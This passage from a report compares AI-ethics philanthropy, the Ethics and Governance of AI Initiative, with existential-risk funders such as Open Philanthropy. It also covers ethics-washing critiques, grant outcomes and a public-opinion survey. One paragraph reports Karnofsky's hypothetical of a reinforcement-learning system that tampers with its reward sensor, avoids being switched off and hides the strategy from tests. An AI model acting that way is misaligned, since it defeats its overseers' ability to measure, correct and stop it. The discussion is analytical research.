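By the time Ochigame's article appeared in 2019, Ito had resigned from his posts at MIT, a visiting professorship at Harvard Law School and the boards of the Knight and MacArthur foundations. He resigned that year after the press revealed his financial ties to Jeffrey Epstein, who had pleaded guilty to a child prostitution charge in Florida before giving the money. Ochigame reports that Epstein gave money to the Media Lab and to Ito's venture funds, but does not link any of it to the Initiative.

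Ito's positions raise a separate question about the Initiative's independence. He directed one of the anchor institutions, helped decide on the early grants, and sat on the board of one of the donors. This was a conflict of interest within philanthropy, and it would have existed even if no technology company had been involved.

Ochigame described a meeting in January 2019 at which Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder and founding co-chair of the Partnership, discussed how promoting AI ethics had become "whitewashing". Neither man responded to The Intercept's requests for comment. Hwang and the Partnership do not appear to have published a reply to the article.

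### Which kinds of rules did the grants support?

The Initiative's grants provide a test of Ochigame's three categories. The table uses Etulain and colleagues' grant figures and covers six grantees whose work they connect to a change in policy or practice.

| Grantee | Amount | Change connected to the grantee's work | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Regina | $275,000 | Accuracy prompts in tests with Google's Jigsaw | No binding rules |
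| Mozilla Foundation | $250,000 | Platforms' own limits on political advertising | No binding rules |
| Oxford Internet Institute | $365,000 | Bias tests in Amazon's software | Technical adjustment, adopted voluntarily |
| AI Now | $662,000 | Canadian proposal to require impact assessments for automated decisions | Mild regulation |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | $235,000 | New York law on disclosing police technology | Mild regulation |
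| ACLU of Massachusetts | $500,000 | Local bans on government face surveillance | Restrictive regulation |

The Oxford grant fits Ochigame's argument best. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, a paper by three Oxford researchers, examined the gap between European discrimination law and automated measures of fairness. Amazon used their work in SageMaker Clarify, a product that lets customers test their AI systems for bias, and publicly credited the paper. Credit from the company itself is stronger evidence of influence than most grantees could offer. But Amazon gave up little by adopting the tests, because customers can choose whether to run them and the company can keep selling the same services.

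Only the face surveillance campaign led to bans. Advocacy groups received four grants totaling $1,235,000, about 5% of the Initiative's money. This was a small share if the aim was to restrict harmful technologies.

The categories are imperfect because they combine a rule's legal force with its burden on companies, and the two can differ. A platform that voluntarily stops running political advertisements gives up revenue. A court order to disclose source code bans nothing, but it can seriously affect a company that relies on secrecy.

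The anchors' grants are also hard to classify because they paid for many different projects, some of which favoured binding rules. Berkman Klein developed the idea of "information fiduciaries", under which internet companies would owe their users a duty of loyalty. It supported the Data Care Act, a US Senate bill of 2018 and 2021 that would have let the Federal Trade Commission enforce such duties. According to the evaluators, the Initiative's outputs also include the 2019 statement in which researchers told courts to abandon pretrial scores. So the Initiative paid for some of the research that Ochigame's side of the argument relied on, and Ochigame's description fits many of the grants but not the whole programme.

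### The charge of ethics washing

Critics call the practice Ochigame describes "ethics-washing", which Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, defines as promoting ethics research and talk to defuse criticism and government regulation without committing to ethical behaviour. He thinks this is easy because the principles of technology ethics are vague, nobody enforces them, companies adapt them to their own interests, and reformers concentrate on individual engineers instead of the businesses that employ them.

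Two of these criticisms apply to the Initiative. Berkman Klein told its funders that it had advised the expert group behind the OECD's AI principles, which 42 countries adopted. Such principles are easy to agree on partly because they don't specify what a company must do. The founders' worry about a "disconnect" between engineers and other experts also resembles the focus on engineers that Green criticises.

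But a company engages in ethics washing only if it uses ethics to protect conduct it doesn't intend to change. The Initiative had no products to protect, so the question is whether companies used its work this way. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (March 2026), the Oxford philosopher Edward Harcourt compared ethics washing to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor. On that definition, Amazon's bias tests would become ethics washing if a customer used a good score to dismiss a well-founded complaint, but they are not ethics washing in themselves.

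Some of this criticism came from Berkman Klein, one of the Initiative's anchors. A working group that met there weekly from 2017 to 2020 produced *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a special journal issue that Green edited. The contributors disagreed about how to deal with the industry. Elettra Bietti looked for a middle ground between ethics washing and "ethics bashing", while others preferred to talk openly about politics or law. It is unclear whether the Initiative paid for the group, but the group included people who doubted the whole approach.

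### Public-interest funding since 2025

Philanthropists have since tried again. In October 2025 ten foundations announced Humanity AI, a five-year programme worth $500 million, more than 20 times what the Initiative awarded. Omidyar Network co-chairs it with the MacArthur Foundation and is the only one of the Initiative's donors among the founding members. The other founding members are the Ford, Mellon, Doris Duke, Lumina, Kapor, Packard and Mozilla foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment. Mozilla had been one of the Initiative's grantees.

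The press presented the coalition as a counterweight more openly than the Initiative's founders had presented the Initiative as one. The Chronicle of Philanthropy, for example, ran the headline *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence*. Members must make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, the arts, work and personal security. Fast Company Middle East's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI* reported that members make grants both separately and together, so the $500 million is not a single fund.

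The joint grants are much smaller so far. Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good* reported $500,000 for AI Now and a $3 million programme on AI and civic life that Data & Society, another former Initiative grantee, helps to lead. It also reported plans for a $10 million open call in summer 2026, compared with the $750,000 the Initiative spent on its only open call.

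Humanity AI also gave the Partnership on AI $500,000, as announced in May (Partnership on AI, 2026). The grant makes the Partnership a little less dependent on corporate money. With it, foundations trying to offset the industry's influence are helping to fund a body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

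## How did it differ from funders concerned with existential risk?

While the Initiative was making its grants, other philanthropists were spending larger sums on existential risk. Two of the most active were the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, helped found Open Philanthropy and give their money through their foundation, Good Ventures. Their fortune came from technology, as did those of the Initiative's two largest donors.

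The Future of Life Institute acted first. After it held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, Elon Musk gave it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. CSER (2015), a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, reported that most of the money was for technical work and the rest for fields such as economics, law and ethics. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reported that nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won grants totalling about $7 million. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now gives the total as $6.5 million. Open Philanthropy supplied $1,186,000 of this first round's funding because it thought Musk's $6 million for the round would leave good proposals unfunded.

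Open Philanthropy's own grants were soon much larger than that programme. In March 2017 it recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit (Open Philanthropy, 2017), which was more than the Initiative awarded in its lifetime. In January 2019 it recommended $55 million over five years to start CSET, a think tank in Washington, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. CSET advises the American government on the security effects of new technology.

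| | The Initiative | Open Philanthropy | Future of Life Institute's 2015 programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2017 to 2022 | AI risk a priority since 2015 | Awards in 2015, for up to three years |
| Sums | $23.3 million | Includes $30 million for OpenAI and $55 million for CSET | $6.5 million to about $7 million |
| Typical recipients | Universities, advocacy groups, newsrooms | AI safety institutes, an AI developer, a security think tank | Academic computer scientists, small safety institutes |
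| Harm to prevent | Damage from AI already in use, such as biased decisions and misinformation | Global catastrophe through misuse of advanced AI or accidents with it | Unintended and possibly disastrous effects of more powerful AI |
| How it chose causes | Looked for fields where people were deploying AI and for voices missing from the debate | Compared causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability | Published research priorities, then held an open call |

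### Choosing by what is at stake

Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, made the case for its choice in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He judged the cause by its importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing about it), and tractability (how much useful work a donor could pay for).

His argument about importance rested on "transformative AI", which he defined as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He thought it had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, by 2036. He expected the results to be good on the whole, but thought they could be catastrophic if someone misused the technology to gain enormous power, or if a highly capable system pursued a badly specified goal and nobody could stop it.

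The second, less familiar danger comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a numerical reward, such as the score in a video game. A system confined to the game can raise its score only by playing well. Karnofsky pointed out that a more capable system, with access to the world outside the game, might do better by tampering with the sensor that reports the reward and then avoiding being switched off. This would correctly solve the problem its designers had set. Tests might also fail to reveal the strategy, because the system would find it only once it had enough capability and access to carry it out.

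Karnofsky gave lower priority to harms from the ordinary spread of AI, such as lost jobs and growing inequality. He expected them to develop gradually, leaving time to respond, and to do less damage at worst. He also thought they were somewhat less neglected. He wrote that AI systems "currently pose few risks" and did not discuss biased risk scores, which ProPublica reported on the same year in "Machine Bias".

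The best argument for this approach is that very large stakes can outweigh a low probability, especially when few others fund the work. Karnofsky knew of no other large private donor focused on the problem apart from Musk, who had turned his attention to OpenAI. Early grants to a small field can also fund the people who will later teach and hire others in it.

This reasoning is hard to apply when its conclusion depends on probabilities nobody knows how to measure. Suppose a donor can either make cars safer, which will certainly save 1,000 lives, or fund research with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people (the numbers are invented). The research saves 8,000 lives on average, so it looks better. But if its chance of success is one in a hundred million, it saves only 80 on average, and the donor should choose car safety. The donor has no way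 to find out by experiment which probability is correct.

Karnofsky accepted much of this. His reservations included the possibility that the work would be futile and the risk that he and his advisers were in an "echo chamber". He responded by funding work that would be useful in many possible futures, above all work that increased the number of technically trained people thinking about the risks. This approach depends less on any one forecast, but it also makes failure hard to recognise. When Open Philanthropy reviewed the Future of Life Institute's projects after a year and a half, it found it "somewhat difficult to assess" whether they had helped the field grow, which was the main purpose of its grant.

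### Starting from AI already in use

Rather than rank causes in this way, the Initiative's founders started from the AI that people already encountered in courts, news feeds and cars, and asked who was missing from the discussion. The Knight Foundation argued that because AI shaped the loans people qualified for and the news they saw, its development could not be "just a computer science issue".

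This led the two funders to trust different people. Karnofsky wanted top AI researchers to lead the thinking about the risks, and he said Open Philanthropy would not have joined the 2015 programme if non-technical staff had picked the winners. The Initiative's founders saw the dominance of technical people as part of the problem.

The best argument for working on present systems is that researchers can find out when they are wrong. Courts record who missed a hearing, so researchers can check a risk score's predictions against what happened, whereas nobody had such records for transformative AI.

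The most visible harms are not necessarily the largest. The Initiative's first fields followed the previous year's news, and harms in the news are likely to attract other donors anyway. Waiting until a technology is in use also works badly if its first serious failure cannot be undone.

A defender of the Initiative could reply that a society learns to govern powerful AI by governing weaker AI first. Courts that have learned to demand source code and cities that have learned to question vendors will be better prepared for more powerful systems. Karnofsky himself thought that questions about surveillance and drones could be "jumping-off points" for work on the misuse of advanced AI. The reply is weaker for the kind of accidents he described, because auditing a court's risk score teaches very little about a system that behaves well until it is capable enough to tamper with its own reward.

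The funders' methods also differed less in practice than on paper. Tim Hwang's question about which work the market would neglect resembled Open Philanthropy's test of neglectedness, though he did not combine it with an estimate of the stakes. Open Philanthropy surveyed the researchers and donors in its field before making large grants, as the Initiative's evaluators later advised future funders to do, but both funders also relied on people they knew. Two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties when it announced the $30 million grant. Of the three funders, only the Future of Life Institute began with an open call.

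### Working with companies and governments

The evaluators described the Initiative as a counterweight to the technology industry, while Open Philanthropy tried to gain influence inside the industry. Under the grant to OpenAI, Karnofsky joined its board and, with one other member, was to oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy expected more benefit from this partnership than from the money.

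Open Philanthropy's reasoning followed from the 20-year forecast. If transformative AI arrived early, the organisations building it would have far more influence over the outcome than those that only studied its risks. A donor with a seat on the board could encourage safety research there and make it a respectable career. The obvious objection is that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on making AI more capable, so the grant also helped pay for the technology that worried the donor. Open Philanthropy responded that OpenAI had plenty of other money, and that a safety-minded partner might change how OpenAI used it.

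Open Philanthropy decided in advance to judge the partnership by whether it produced "concrete differences" in what OpenAI did. It planned informal reviews each year and a fuller one before any renewal. The Initiative never agreed on an equivalent test for its grants to the anchor institutions.

The two funders also differed over regulation. In 2016 Karnofsky thought that government regulation of AI would probably be unhelpful or even harmful, because it could slow useful systems or drive research underground or abroad. Three years later Open Philanthropy listed premature regulation among the risks of funding CSET. It wanted the think tank to give officials careful advice before they faced pressure to act, and to warn them against equating technological superiority with security. It argued that a race for superiority could make accidents more likely.

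The Initiative, by contrast, helped pay for a campaign that won local bans. The disagreement came mostly from different views of existing technology. If current systems are largely beneficial, regulating them early does some harm and little good, but the rules may already be late if a city's police can use face recognition to track people who have done nothing wrong.

### Shared donors and grantees

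The Initiative's founders did not present it as a rival to funders concerned with existential risk. When the Knight Foundation explained how the fund differed from other efforts, it said important contributions had come from the White House, Data & Society, the Partnership on AI, AI Now and AI100, a long-running Stanford study of AI's effects. The foundation said there was room for different approaches, and it did not mention any group devoted to existential risk or argue against concern about such risk.

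The donors overlapped a little. The Hewlett Foundation, one of the Initiative's smaller donors, also supported CSET. According to CSET, its funding for 2019 to 2025 totaled more than $100 million, most of it from Open Philanthropy.

Etulain and colleagues list two grants to centres that also studied the long-term future of AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which worked on existential risk, received $250,000. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge received $252,291. Together they received about 2% of the Initiative's grant money.

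Even that figure overstates how much went to long-term concerns, because the Leverhulme grant paid for work that is relevant today, for example to a person refused a loan by an algorithm. It funded technical research on making algorithms interpretable, meaning that people can understand how they reach their results, and workshops on how far European data protection law requires this.

GovAI, one of the Initiative's grantees, was closer to Open Philanthropy's part of the field. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) records a grant of $1,995,425 to the institute, which hosted GovAI. That was eight times what the Initiative gave GovAI. The Initiative's money supported research on AI experts' expectations and their views on governance. Etulain and colleagues found that the British government cited GovAI's work, alongside that of Data & Society, in its reply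 to a House of Lords committee on AI.

The Future of Life Institute's call also funded projects that the Initiative could plausibly have supported, including Manuela Veloso's on AI systems that explain their decisions and Heather Roff's on human control over weapons. The Initiative did fund a Harvard programme on algorithms in war. But the Future of Life Institute also paid for work with no counterpart in the Initiative's portfolio, such as mathematical models of an AI system that would not resist its programmers' attempts to correct its goals. Even Open Philanthropy had "strong reservations" about the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which produced those models. It still gave that institute $500,000 in 2016 and later increased its support to $3,750,000 over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2017).

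### A survey that both sides paid for

The clearest product of the overlap is a survey of American opinion that the Initiative and Good Ventures funded together. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported the answers of 2,000 adults whom the polling company YouGov questioned in June 2018. YouGov matched its respondents to a random sample of the population. The researchers preregistered nearly all of their analysis, which made it harder to search for striking results afterwards.

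The survey covered 13 problems that AI might cause. Each respondent saw five, chosen at random, and estimated how likely each was to affect large numbers of people within ten years. They also rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage each one carefully. The list mixed the concerns of both kinds of funder. It included bias in criminal justice and hiring, but also "value alignment", the problem of getting AI to act in line with human values, and "critical AI systems failure", an accident that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

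*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reported that respondents, on average, rated every problem between "somewhat important" and "very important". They put four at the top: surveillance, cyber attacks, data privacy and the use of AI to spread false or harmful content. The paper grouped the rest by how likely respondents thought they were. Hiring bias and value alignment fell into a middle group, while criminal justice bias and critical AI systems failure were both in the least likely group.

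So neither funder could claim that the public shared its priorities. The Initiative's best-known cause and Open Philanthropy's worst case were both in the bottom group. The top four issues were closer to the Initiative's work on misinformation and surveillance, but the media was covering those subjects heavily at the time.

Respondents rated critical systems failure less important than value alignment, although the description of value alignment mentioned only harms such as an AI system physically hurting people. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that respondents rated the disaster lower because they considered it unlikely, not because they cared less about mass death than about injuries. If so, the public was already doing a rough version of Karnofsky's calculation, but with a lower probability or less weight on the size of the disaster.

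The survey also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost every economically relevant task better than the median human today. The median respondent gave it a 54% chance of arriving by 2028. Only slightly more respondents supported developing it (31%) than opposed it (27%). More expected it to be harmful (34%) than good (26%), and 12% thought it would be extremely bad, possibly causing human extinction. Many Americans thus took the possibility seriously but did not consider it the most pressing problem.

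Respondents with degrees in computer science or engineering also rated all 13 problems as less important than other respondents did. This fits the founders' belief in a gap between engineers and everyone else, though it cannot show which side was right. University researchers were among the groups most trusted to develop AI in the public interest. Half of respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in them, almost the same share as for the American military. This gives some support to the decision to base the Initiative at universities.

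Etulain and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a public opinion survey by GovAI had been "funded but, not yet published". They probably meant a later survey than the one Zhang and Dafoe published in January 2019. Zhang and Dafoe said in that publication that the Initiative's grant would support further surveys in Europe, China and elsewhere.

### Do the two concerns compete?

People who work on present harms sometimes complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms. Funders of work on advanced AI have also worried about distraction. In 2015 Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, complained that the scenario in the *Terminator* films "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI" (Kumar quotes him in the announcement of the grants).

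The survey gives some reason to doubt that either of the two concerns displaces the other in people's minds. People's ratings of a problem's importance depended more on who they were than on which problem they were rating. About 85% of those over 73 called each problem very important, compared with 40% of those under 38. People who worried about one danger tended to belong to groups that worried about the others. But respondents rated the problems separately and never had to choose between them, as donors with fixed budgets and legislators with limited time must.

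Zhang and Dafoe also had some respondents read about AI's threat to humanity before answering questions about military spending on AI and cooperation with China. The warning did not change their preferences. The test concerned an arms race, so it doesn't show whether such warnings weaken support for action on biased courts or misinformation. But it suggests that reading one warning is not enough to change people's political priorities.

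Donors cannot spend the same dollar twice, but Open Philanthropy's preference for neglected problems pointed towards a division of labour. Each grant the Initiative made for work on present harms gave Open Philanthropy a small reason to spend its own money elsewhere. There is no sign that Open Philanthropy would have given the Initiative the millions it spent elsewhere if it had never worried about transformative AI.

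Researchers on one project in the Future of Life Institute's programme proposed to model how donors should divide their money between AI risks that might arrive soon and those that might arrive much later. They noted that people tend to be better at solving problems close at hand, and that a distant problem can wait for a larger workforce, while work on a near one "has to happen now if it is to happen at all". They were writing about superintelligent machines, but the same reasoning favours the Initiative's choice of fields, because a defendant whom a court jails based on a risk score cannot wait for the field to grow.
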